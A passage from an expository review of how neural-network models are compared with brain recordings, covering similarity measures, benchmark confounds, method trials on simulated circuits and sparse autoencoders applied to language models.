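where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the patterns of activity that vary most across stimuli are similar in the two systems. CKA ignores each unit's mean activity, the overall scale, and any rotation of the activation space. It does not ignore stretching along one direction, so a few directions with large variance can dominate the score. In the example, CKA is 0.96 for the first network and 0.99 for the one that detects only backgrounds.

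Even a perfect model cannot score 1 on real recordings, because the brain's response to a stimulus varies from one presentation to the next. Researchers use repeated presentations to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. If the stimulus accounts for 40% of the variance in a voxel's responses, the ceiling for R² is 0.4, and a model with an R² of 0.3 has reached 75% of it. As is typical, *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) divides each person's RSA score by that person's ceiling and reports the highest score among a model's layers. Unless researchers choose the layer on separate data, picking the highest score favours models with many layers, because they have more chances to score well by luck.

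### The case for reading high scores as shared computation

In 2014, two teams compared image-recognition networks with the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that supports object recognition. One team used linear regression on recordings from single neurons and the other used RSA on fMRI. Both found a resemblance, even though the networks had learned to classify photographs, not to imitate a brain. One explanation is that the task itself leads both systems to similar solutions. This fits what *Only Brains Align with Brains* calls the contravariance principle: a harder task has fewer possible solutions, so two systems that both solve it are more likely to be alike.

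Brain-Score, a public benchmark that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks vision models by how well they predict neural activity in four areas of the primate ventral stream, the last of which is the inferotemporal cortex (IT). The ranking also reflects how closely the models' behaviour, including their errors, matches that of humans and monkeys. A model should be less likely to match many datasets by accident than to match one.

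Doerig and colleagues defend neuroconnectionism, a broader research programme that does not depend on any single model or score. They borrow from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who distinguished a programme's core assumptions from the surrounding "belt" of hypotheses that researchers test and replace. The core of neuroconnectionism is the idea that neural networks are the best language for theories of brain computation, and any particular network belongs to the belt. On this view, if tiny changes to an image fool a network but not a person, researchers should look for the missing mechanism instead of abandoning networks.

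On this view, the programme deserves support as long as it keeps producing new predictions that turn out to be right. Doerig and colleagues give an example from monkey IT, where some regions had no known preference for any kind of object. Bao and colleagues used the late layers of an object-recognition network to define a few dimensions along which objects vary, and found that cells in these regions responded along the same dimensions. This is stronger evidence than a high score on an existing dataset, because the experimenters learned something new about the cells by using the network.

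Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that RSA sometimes fails to distinguish between architectures, and that among more recent networks, better task performance no longer brings better predictions of neural firing. The study of more than 600 models described earlier did find a link between task performance and neural prediction, though it was weaker for vision than for language.

Another difficulty is deciding how high a model's score has to be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the differences between individual brains as the standard. Researchers choose a measure and calculate the distance between every pair of brains, then between the model and each brain. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of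 a whole organism also has to match the organism's behaviour.

The animal-to-animal standard is usually lower than the noise ceiling, because one brain predicts another less well than it predicts itself. Some benchmarks are nearly saturated by this standard. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal level on common datasets from macaque IT and mouse visual cortex, but the best models are far below it in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex. They conclude that the field needs new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

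With few animals, however, a model may pass only because the test is too weak to find a difference. Three animals, for example, give only three pairs of brains to compare. The test also misses any difference that the chosen measure misses, so a background detector could pass if the backgrounds in the stimuli were informative enough.

### What might drive the predictions

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) dispute the view that deep networks are the best models of biological vision. They trace this view to findings that the networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and better predict human errors and brain responses. They object that these findings come from observational datasets. Shapes, textures and backgrounds vary together in photographs, so good predictions do not show which features the network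 and the brain share. For example, people identify objects mainly by shape, while many networks rely on texture. Such a network can still predict brain responses because objects with similar shapes often have similar textures.

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) measured the effect of one such confound in a dataset that Brain-Score uses. Macaques had viewed 3,200 images of objects on random backgrounds while experimenters recorded from IT. Malhotra and Bowers fitted the usual linear mapping for four networks and tested it on 168 pairs of images, each pair showing the same object from the same viewpoint on different backgrounds. They gave each network either the image that the monkey had seen or the other image in the pair. If the score reflected only object recognition, using the other image should have made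 little difference, but it reduced the share of neural variance that the networks predicted by more than half.

Feather and colleagues reply that this misunderstands what IT does. Earlier work showed that IT encodes more than an object's category, so a model that predicts its responses to backgrounds is getting something right. The reply is correct about IT. Even an exact copy of a monkey's IT would make worse predictions if it were shown a different background from the monkey, so the drop does not show that the networks differ from IT, though it does show that much of the score has little to do with recognising objects, which Brain-Score was meant to assess. A useful control would be to predict the monkey's responses from a second monkey's responses to the swapped images, instead of from the network's. If predictions fell by a similar amount, the networks' reliance on backgrounds would resemble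 IT's.

Other criticisms concern the measures themselves. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) cites work arguing that selecting models by linear predictivity favours representations that suit linear regression, which may not be the more brain-like ones. It also cites a finding that simple features can contribute more to similarity scores than complex ones. This would be a serious problem for anyone studying a network's mechanism, because a complex feature that is decisive for the output might barely affect the score.

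The article by Bowers and colleagues drew 29 commentaries. Schrimpf and others object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives and avoid the public benchmarks on which rival models could be compared. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, treat networks as a language for stating hypotheses, much as Doerig and colleagues do, so the failure of some networks does not count against networks in general. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value high-capacity models because they offer one framework for many psychological phenomena. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that there are problems and look to training data and learning algorithms for the solution.

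In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. They agree that networks will play an important role in modelling vision, but they think researchers should build models to explain rather than predict, and should stop emphasising predictive success on observational benchmarks while playing down failures.

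Asking for an alternative model is reasonable when the question is which model to use, but a confounded test is still confounded even if nobody has a better model. *From Prediction to Understanding* makes a similar point with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted planetary motion accurately from a false theory. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of evidence is required. An experiment that varies one feature at a time can show which features a network and a brain share, which a score averaged over natural images usually can't do.

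### How Brain-Score combines behaviour with neural data

Brain-Score's overall score is an average of behavioural and neural scores, so a model can make up for a poor neural score with a good behavioural one. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, found that behavioural scores explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score and neural scores 33.33%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two scores are correlated.) The top two models in the overall ranking were 71st and 75th by neural score.

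Behavioural scores affect a model's average more than neural scores do because they vary more between models. If behavioural scores range from 0.2 to 0.6 and neural scores from 0.4 to 0.5, going from the worst to the best behavioural score adds 0.2 to the average, while going from the worst to the best neural score adds only 0.05.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways to combine the scores. Rescaling every measure to the same mean and spread gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original. Behaviour still dominated the ranking because a few models had extreme neural scores. Averaging each model's rank on every measure changed the order much more, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.47 with the original.

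No formula can fully solve this problem, because the average correlation between measures was only 0.198 across 80 models and 69 measures. Ahlert and colleagues suggest that, if the measures are sound, alignment has many dimensions. To use neural data to choose between models with similar behaviour, researchers need to compare those models' neural scores directly, since averaging neural and behavioural scores hides the cases where they conflict.

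### Different models with the same score

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues tested how well alignment scores distinguish between models. They used fMRI recordings from ten people who each watched 1,102 three-second videos. The 1,000 training clips appeared three times each and the 102 test clips ten times each, so the test data were less noisy. The analysis covered 19 regions of the visual cortex, from early areas such as V1 to higher areas in the ventral and dorsal streams.

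Of the 47 models, 26 had the same architecture and learned from the same images of indoor scenes, but on different tasks, such as adding colour or estimating depth. The others included image classifiers, video classifiers and CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They also included VGGT, which reconstructs the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and the V-JEPA 2 family, which learns from video by predicting the features of hidden parts. For each region, Höfling and colleagues used the training clips to choose each model's best layer, then calculated that layer's RSA score and linear predictivity on the test clips.

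V-JEPA 2 models had the highest overall scores on both measures, but two CLIP models and VGGT were also among the best, despite large differences in architecture, training data and objective. Höfling and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ten people to calculate a 95% interval for the top model's average score, and counted any model whose average fell within that interval as tied with the top one. Most regions had several such models. This definition of a tie is generous because every model's score comes from the same ten people. A model could be slightly worse in all ten and still count as tied if scores varied widely from person to person.

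Höfling and colleagues also compared the models with the brain-to-brain level, which they estimated by using one person's activity in a region to predict another's. The best models reached or exceeded this level in almost every region with linear predictivity, but not with RSA. In V1, the best V-JEPA 2 model had an RSA score of 0.22, 57% of this level.

One person's fMRI data contain noise, which limits how well they can predict anyone else's, whereas a network's activations are noise-free. A network can therefore have a linear score above the brain-to-brain level without resembling a brain more closely than another brain does. Höfling and colleagues also calculated a reference that is less affected by noise, using the average activity of nine people to predict the tenth person's. It was substantially higher, and they suggest it may be a more meaningful target.

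To separate the tied models, they looked at how well the same activity predicts other regions. An alignment pattern is the list of scores

[M(*P*, *T*₁), M(*P*, *T*₂), …, M(*P*, *T*₁₉)]

where M is the chosen measure, *P* is the activity of one brain region or one network layer, and *T*₁ to *T*₁₉ are the activities of another person's 19 regions. If a layer really resembles V1, its pattern should look like the pattern obtained when *P* is someone's V1.

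Suppose, as an invented example, that one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 with a score of 1.0, an intermediate area with 0.7 and a face-selective area with 0.2. Layer A scores 0.5, 0.35 and 0.1 on the same regions, and layer B scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The layers are tied on V1, but the correlation with the brain's pattern of scores is 1 for layer A and −0.62 for layer B. Layer B predicts the face area better than it predicts V1, which real V1 activity does not do. Because this correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, a layer with uniformly weak scores could still correlate perfectly. Höfling and colleagues therefore required a model to match the best one on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

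The patterns were very consistent from person to person and differed between regions. In six regions, they also resembled the anatomical connections between regions more than chance would predict, based on scans of 1,065 other people. No model matched the brain's patterns as closely as other brains did. Requiring a good pattern match greatly reduced the number of candidate models for most regions and excluded the V-JEPA 2 models from most of them. Those models had similar linear scores for V1 and higher areas, so they predict the visual cortex well but are poor models of how its regions differ.

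Alignment patterns can thus separate models that an ordinary score cannot. But the test assumes that a whole layer should correspond to one region. A layer that represents all the features V1 does, along with more complex ones, would fail even if some of its units computed exactly what V1 computes. A layer that passes has reproduced the relations between regions for these videos, but different computations might produce the same relations.

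### Predicting the brain during a video game

Testing the fitted mapping on unfamiliar conditions also makes the comparison harder. In *Brittle Brain Encoding*, Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025) used fMRI from five people who each played the video game Super Mario Bros. for 13 to 18 hours. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network to play 20 levels, rewarding it for making progress and surviving. They then ran replays of the people's games through the network and used its activations to predict the people's brain activity. For comparison, they also made predictions from an untrained network's activations and from the contents of the game console's memory.

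On new playthroughs of the 20 levels, all three had similar scores, with an R² of about 0.3 in the best-predicted regions. The trained network scored slightly higher than the untrained one, which scored slightly higher than the console memory. The console memory can predict brain activity without working like a brain, because it records everything that happens in the game and a linear mapping can pick out whatever varies with brain activity. All three did far worse on two levels that Harel and colleagues had not used to train the network or fit the mappings. For most participants and models, this drop was larger than any difference between the models.

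Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026), in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, used the same dataset to study the effect of the training objective. Earlier studies had compared networks that also differed in architecture or training data, but this one trained three kinds of network with the same basic architecture on the same game images. One learned to play by reinforcement learning, one to predict a particular person's button presses, and one to reproduce the features of a pretrained image classifier.

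On the familiar levels, the reinforcement-learning network predicted brain activity best, followed by the imitation network, the vision network and an untrained one. The ranking was statistically reliable, but the networks differed by less than one percentage point of variance. They also predicted the same parts of the brain, and maps of their scores for the same person had an average correlation of 0.97. Paugam and colleagues had expected the networks trained to act to do better in brain areas that control movement, but they did not find this.

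The reinforcement-learning and imitation networks predicted brain activity better as they improved at their tasks during training. However, the reinforcement-learning network did not predict brain activity better on the levels it played well. Its brain-prediction scores varied across levels almost exactly as the imitation network's did, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99, so the scores depended more on the level than on what the network had learned to do. This complicates using the improvement during training as evidence that competence produces brain-like representations.

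On the two held-out levels, predictions were much worse for every network, and the vision network often did worse than predicting the mean. The editors of eLife, which published the study, considered the evidence incomplete on whether the networks' training caused the decline. The untrained network's predictions also got worse, although it had not learned from any level. Paugam and colleagues attribute this to the linear mapping, which they had fitted to the other 20 levels. One reviewer suspected that the two held-out levels were unusual. Two levels are too few to decide between these explanations, and Paugam and colleagues recommend testing a larger and more controlled variety of levels.

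It is also unclear why the networks' brain scores were so similar on the familiar levels. The different objectives may have produced similar representations, or the representations may have differed in ways the scores could not detect. Another reviewer suggested using RSA or CKA to compare the networks with each other. If their activations turned out to be very different, the second explanation would be the right one.

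## Trials of the methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can test whether a method can tell different systems apart by trying it on systems whose mechanisms are known. They record from an artificial network or a simulated circuit as they would from an animal's brain, apply the method to the recordings, and check the result against the known mechanism. In 2017, Jonas and Kording did this with a microprocessor and found that standard neuroscience analyses can fail to recover its logic.

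These trials are usually easier than real experiments. The recordings often have no noise and cover much more of the system, and the correct model may be among the candidates. There is little reason to trust a method with a brain if it fails under these conditions. Its performance in the trial is only an upper bound on how well it can work with real recordings, where it may still fail. The kind of error also matters, since two architectures that the method confuses may use the same algorithm.

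### Identifying a network's architecture

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested linear predictivity and CKA on systems whose workings are known. They had compared trained vision networks with macaque recordings and found that very different architectures scored almost the same. In IT, the standard deviation across networks was 0.016.

Han and colleagues used six networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, applying the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S also has recurrent connections. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 combines patches of the image through fully connected layers. Han and colleagues treated each network in turn as the brain, sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers, and compared them with all six candidate models. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with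 different random starting weights. For MLP-Mixer, it was an exact copy.

Linear predictivity gave the correct architecture the highest median score for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The recurrent network CORnet-S was the best match for some ResNet18 layers, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had recurrent connections. Han and colleagues note that a 2019 study used similar reasoning about real brains, arguing for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

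The confusion is somewhat reasonable, since a ResNet that used the same weights in successive layers would essentially be a recurrent network spread out over layers. The two kinds of network may therefore compute in similar ways. But ResNet18 does not share weights between layers, and the conclusion about its connections would still be wrong.

With 3,000 units sampled per layer, CKA identified the correct architecture for every target, but some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the correct one was an exact copy of the target. The margins were much clearer when Han and colleagues used all the units in each layer. Real recordings are much sparser than either test. They roughly estimate that matching the coverage of current single-neuron recordings would mean sampling between 1 and 200 units per layer.

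To measure how well a score separates the correct architecture from the others, they defined an identifiability index:

index = (*s*₌ − *s̄*≠) / (*s*₌ + *s̄*≠)

Here *s*₌ is the score of the candidate with the target's architecture, and *s̄*≠ is the average score of the other candidates. If the correct candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. Because the index uses an average, it can be positive even when a wrong candidate scores highest. For example, if the five wrong candidates score 0.85, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is still 0.6 and the index is still 0.14, but the candidate scoring 0.85 beats the correct one.

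The choice of images made a large difference. The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for the images of texture and noise that Brain-Score used for the early visual areas V1 and V2. This was true even for the networks' early layers, which researchers usually compare with those areas. Photographs collected from the web worked as well as the networks' own training images, and often better. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the other sets had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

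Neuroscientists often ask about a general design principle, such as whether the brain does something like a transformer's attention, and do not expect any candidate to match the brain in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, excluding any candidate with the target's exact architecture. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost all layers. Across the three targets, the difference between the group averages was not statistically significant in 15 layers for CKA and 10 for linear predictivity. A researcher who compared one network of each kind could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli for the specific question instead. For instance, to find out whether a system has only local connections, an experimenter could test whether the response to one part of an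 image depends on distant parts.

Other trials add some of the complications of real data. Researchers do not know exactly how each fMRI voxel combines the activity of its neurons. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulates this by averaging the units of a known network over small areas of the image, with random weights, and analysing the averages with models that lack information about how they were made. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests behavioural comparisons. It fits each network's readout to people's judgements of which of several objects is the odd one out, uses the fitted network to simulate new judgements, and refits every candidate to those. The best-fitting candidate was not always the network that had generated the judgements.

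### A simulated zebrafish

An account of a mechanism has to specify which units influence which, as well as the general architecture. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tests whether fitted models recover these influences in a simulated zebrafish larva. The larva swims in simulated water and follows moving stripes, as real larvae do, and its neural circuit is based on findings from real fish. The fitted models cover 36 units of this circuit. Eight are in the early pretectum, which receives motion signals from the eyes and holds them for a fraction of a second. Another 24 are in the late pretectum, which combines the signals from the two eyes, and the other four control swimming and turning.

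The larva saw stripes move in four conditions: outward for both eyes, inward for both, outward for the left eye and inward for the right, and the reverse. The simulation produced 400,000 samples of activity, one per millisecond. Lueckmann and colleagues used three of the conditions to fit and select models and kept the fourth as an out-of-distribution test. Each model had to predict the activity of all 36 units over the next 256 milliseconds.

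They first tried the true circuit as a model. When it received the visual input and the times at which the larva swam, its error was as small as the computer's numerical precision allowed. When they set the visual input to zero, it did worse than a naive baseline that repeats each unit's last value. The reason is that activity in this circuit decays without input. When the larva is not swimming, each unit in the early pretectum follows

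*h*(*t*) = 0.99 *h*(*t* − 1) + 0.01 × visual drive

with *t* in milliseconds. If a unit starts at 0.8 and the drive is zero, the model predicts that its activity will fall to 0.29 after 100 milliseconds and to 0.06 after 256. But the stripes keep moving, so the real activity may stay near 0.8, as the naive baseline predicts.

Ranking models by prediction error can therefore put the true mechanism below an obviously wrong one if the models lack an important input. But setting the input to zero is a severe version of this test. Estimating the input from recent activity instead, and assuming it continues, would probably reduce the error of a model with the true circuit.

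Next, Lueckmann and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to search for models. It repeatedly edited the code of earlier candidates to produce new ones, up to 500 in all. The search favoured candidates with low error on validation data from the three familiar conditions. The researchers ran the search once without information about the circuit and once with a map of its connections. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and lower errors in the table are better.

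| | Best model, no map | Median of top 50, no map | Best model, with map | Median of top 50, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar conditions | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Prediction error, held-out condition | 0.140 | 0.0083 | 0.00027 | 0.00030 |
| Error in the influences between units | 8.33 | 7.58 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Without the map, the best model was almost perfect in familiar conditions, but its error was more than 2,500 times larger in the held-out condition. To see which influences it had learned, Lueckmann and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each unit would alter every other unit one step later. In the true circuit, late pretectal units depend on the early ones and not on each other. The model had largely missed the influence of the early units and predicted the late ones from their own past activity. Activity changes little in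 one millisecond, so past activity predicts the next step well in familiar conditions.

The map showed which early units connect to which late ones, but not how strongly or whether they excite or inhibit. Using the map, the search found a model that recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections. This model also predicted how the circuit returns to rest after a disturbance, whereas the best model found without the map produced oscillations that do not occur in the true circuit.

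The search had to infer the signs and strengths from the activity, so recovering them was a success. But the map and its accompanying instructions ruled out connections within the late pretectum, so the search did not avoid that error on its own. The instructions also specified which visual signal drives each early unit and that swimming changes how these units update. A wiring diagram of a real brain would not provide all of this information, and it could contain mistakes.

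Lueckmann and colleagues recommend ranking models by their performance in new conditions, but the table only partly supports this. The typical model among the top 50 without the map had a held-out error about 17 times lower than the best one's, but its influences were almost as wrong. This may be because the researchers measured influences with the visual input switched off and all units equally active, a state the models had probably never been in. A single held-out condition may also not be enough to expose every wrong connection.

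### Recovering hidden states without their dynamics

A model could also contain the right internal variables and still be wrong about how they change. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested for this with the classic model of the nerve impulse, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It has three hidden variables, or gates, *n*, *m* and *h*. The potassium conductance is proportional to *n*⁴ and the sodium conductance to *m*³*h*. Each gate *x* moves towards a level that depends on the voltage *V*:

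d*x*/d*t* = (*x*∞(*V*) − *x*) / τₓ(*V*)

Zang and colleagues trained models on the current and voltage, but not the gates, from 2,600 simulated recordings. In some recordings, the experimenter injected a current and measured the voltage. In the others, known as voltage clamp, the experimenter set the voltage and measured the current. After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a readout from the latent variables and the voltage to the true gates. They then used the same readout to translate the model's dynamics into rates of change for the gates, and compared these with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.

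Under voltage clamp, the readout recovered *m* with an R² above 0.99, but at the same points the R² for the rate of change of *m* was only 0.27 with three latent variables, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six. The test was not too strict, because when Zang and colleagues replaced the latent variables with disguised versions of the true gates, the rates of change had an R² of 0.995 or 0.970, depending on the disguise.

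Small errors in a fast variable can produce large errors in its rate of change. If a decoded gate is wrong by 0.02, this contributes an error of 0.004 per millisecond to the rate when the time constant is 5 milliseconds, and 0.1 per millisecond when it is 0.2 milliseconds. The translated dynamics can also disagree with the equations at the decoded value itself, and this second error may cancel the first or add to it. In the true equations, the rate of change of *m* depends only on *m* and the voltage, but in the fitted models the other latent variables still helped to predict it, so the models had not learned the same rule.

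The high R² for *m* also came in large part from the voltage given to the readout. Under voltage clamp, the voltage alone predicted *m* with an R² of 0.976. In the recordings with injected current, three latent variables alone had an R² of 0.05. Adding the measured voltage raised this to 0.89, but adding the model's predicted voltage raised it only to 0.41. Giving measured data to a readout can therefore make a model's internal state look more accurate than it is.

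Sequence models with other architectures had the same gap between states and dynamics. The findings apply only to the models and readouts that Zang and colleagues tried, though the gap remained with larger readouts. The same two questions arise for models of learning, and Miller and colleagues checked both in their trial with a simulated Q-learner.

### Good predictions from the wrong landscape

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the activity of single neurons ramps up gradually or jumps during a decision. According to *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022), a Nautilus article, incidental variation in neural activity can make a neuron that follows one model look as if it follows the other, and both models may be wrong. A flexible model can cover many possibilities, but researchers then have to choose among the many versions that fitting produces.

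Researchers fitting a flexible model usually choose the version that best predicts held-out data. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, tested this rule on simulated spikes. In their framework, a latent variable moves through a landscape under random pushes, and its position determines how often a neuron fires. Valleys in the landscape are attractors, states the activity tends to return to. The fitting procedure adjusts the landscape step by step, so researchers can compare each version with the true landscape.

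The procedure found the true shape partway through, then added valleys that the true landscape lacked. These false valleys hardly affected predictions for new data, so many different landscapes scored almost equally well, and noise in the validation data could determine which scored highest. The best predictor was close to the truth in some simulations but had false valleys in others.

Genkin and Engel instead fit separate samples of the data and compare landscapes of equal complexity. True features should appear in every sample, while features that come from noise should differ, so Genkin and Engel keep the most complex landscape on which the samples agree. This worked on the simulated data. In recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where activity alternates between vigorous and faint firing, it gave a landscape with two valleys, which suggests that the neurons switch between two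 states instead of fluctuating around one. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* extends the method to activity whose statistics change over time.

Agreement between samples protects against noise but cannot reveal an error that affects every sample in the same way, such as one caused by unrecorded neurons.

### Errors caused by unrecorded neurons

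Researchers often train a recurrent network to reproduce neural recordings and then study the network in place of the brain. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next and no pattern sustains itself.

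They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording. The fits were excellent, but both models looked like line attractors. Researchers often test for a line attractor by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the model's two longest time constants, and they have treated scores above 1 as evidence for one. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern decayed at least 64 times more slowly than the next.

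A chain needs many stages to hold information for a long time, and a model with only a few latent variables does not have enough of them. It can produce slow activity only by including a pattern that sustains itself. The same error appears when the model describes the recorded neurons directly. Suppose that researchers record only the last neuron of a chain, *x*, which receives input from an unrecorded neuron, *u*, and has no connection to itself. If noise drives every neuron equally and the recording is long, the general formula that Qian and colleagues derive reduces to

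estimated self-connection = Cov(*u*, *x*) / Var(*x*)

The true value is 0, but *u* drives *x*, so the two are correlated, and the effect of *u* is counted in the model as an effect of *x* itself. In a chain of two neurons, the estimate is 1/3. In a chain of 100, it is 0.91, and the model's activity decays about 11 times more slowly than that of a real neuron without input. A longer recording only makes the wrong estimate more precise, and separate samples would give about the same value.

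An unrecorded unit left the answer undetermined in the small feedback networks of He and colleagues, whereas here the fit gives a definite but wrong answer. Qian and colleagues also found that several common fitting methods produced false attractors in models of nonlinear circuits, including extra stable states and repeating loops.

The method recovers a line attractor when the circuit has one, even from 5% of the neurons. It would have seemed reliable if it had been tested only on that circuit. But it also finds a line attractor in the chain, so finding one in a brain with this method is weak evidence that the brain has one. This matters for studies that have inferred line attractors from fitted models. Qian and colleagues conclude that experimenters should test for an attractor by disturbing the neural activity directly.

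Sparse recordings also cause errors that vary from one sample of neurons to another. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an idealised researcher who knows the equations of the latent dynamics and how each recorded neuron relates to them. If the sample is extremely sparse, even this researcher's reconstruction can be very inaccurate. Comparing different samples of neurons could reveal these errors, and recording more neurons reduces them.

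### Conditions under which recovery worked

Several trials succeeded because the researchers could restrict the candidate models correctly. For the simulated zebrafish, they used the map of connections to do this. *JEDI* restricts the number of independent patterns in a network's connections. In one trial, a simulated network of 200 units received oscillating inputs of different frequencies. The restricted version recovered how the network's rotating activity changed with the input frequency, but an unrestricted version did not. In another trial, the method recovered the arrangement of fixed points in a network trained on a memory task. But for the main simulated dataset, the researchers set the number of patterns to the true value, five, which they would not know for a brain.

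Fitting a network to a circuit's output and to recordings from even a small share of its neurons can make the network's activity more realistic. *Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Performance and Intrinsic Population Dynamics* (2020) describes networks fitted to both the output of a simulated motor circuit and the activity of 1% of its neurons. They generalised better than networks fitted to the output alone, and their activity captured the main patterns shared across the whole circuit. This does not show that the fitted networks had the right connections, because similar activity can come from different connections, as it did in the line attractor and the chain.

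The methods also worked better when the data covered more of what drives the system. The zebrafish models needed the visual input, and CKA separated architectures more clearly when it had every unit. Zang and colleagues found that including the experimenter's actions can matter as much. They compared two versions of a method that learns equations from data, giving only one the experimenter's commands as input. Both decoded the gates about equally well in new experiments, with an R² of about 0.74. For rates of change under voltage clamp, R² was 0.63 with the commands and negative without them.

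Interventions during the recording can, in principle, make the latent dynamics identifiable. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves this for a class of nonlinear models, up to a linear transformation and a constant shift of the latent variables. The proof also covers experiments on people with electrodes in the brain, where stimulation saturates the channels at the stimulated sites and researchers have to discard them. Without those channels, two different latent states might look the same, but the result still holds, under the proof's other assumptions, if the data for every set of discarded channels also include periods without active stimulation.

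## Brain responses as a test of features found in language models

Researchers can check an account of the simulated circuits against a known mechanism, but the mechanism of a large language model is not fully known. Interpretability researchers can describe the model's activations as combinations of features, such as one that is active when the text describes a place, but different methods produce different features. If human brain responses to language reflect similar features, brain recordings might help researchers choose between these descriptions.

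### An early attempt with whole layers

In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) proposed using brain recordings to interpret networks that process language. They took fMRI recordings of eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second, and gave the same text to four networks. They fitted a linear mapping from the networks' activations to the recordings. Some brain regions respond to connected text but not to isolated words, so a layer that predicts activity in those regions probably carries information about longer stretches of text. In the three networks with several layers to compare, the middle layers predicted brain activity best when the network received more than 15 words of context.

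This reasoning depends on knowing what a brain region does. Toneva and Wehbe warn that if the same region is active when people count objects and when they speak silently, this doesn't show that people talk to themselves while counting. They therefore drew conclusions only when the region's function was well studied or when a network layer and a known process predicted the same part of the signal.

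Toneva and Wehbe also used the recordings to suggest a change to a network. In BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, the attention heads learn to give some words more weight than others. They replaced the learned attention in one layer at a time with equal weights for all words. In the first six layers, this improved the predictions of brain activity for contexts of up to 25 words. They then gave the altered networks 13 grammar tests, such as choosing "is" over "are" in "the game that the guard hates is bad". The altered networks did significantly better than the original on eight tests and about as well on four. A network altered at layer 11, where the change worsened the predictions of brain activity most, did no better than the original on 12 of the 13.

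The eight improvements are the best results from several networks, each with a different layer altered. The network altered at layer 6 improved from 89% to 92% when the verb came after a clause like "that the guard hates", but fell from 95% to 91% when the verb was inside the clause. The experiment shows that brain recordings can suggest useful changes to a network, but it doesn't show that a layer works better because it resembles the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests that link more directly, using models trained to predict brain activity poorly.

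### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides a layer's activations into smaller parts that researchers can compare with the brain separately. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, use a standard version. It turns an activation vector *x* into a longer vector of features *f*, then reconstructs *x* from them:

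*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, *x* has 1,600 numbers and *f* has 16,384, of which about 50 are active at a time. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activity. Researchers usually read the passages that activate a feature most, then name it.

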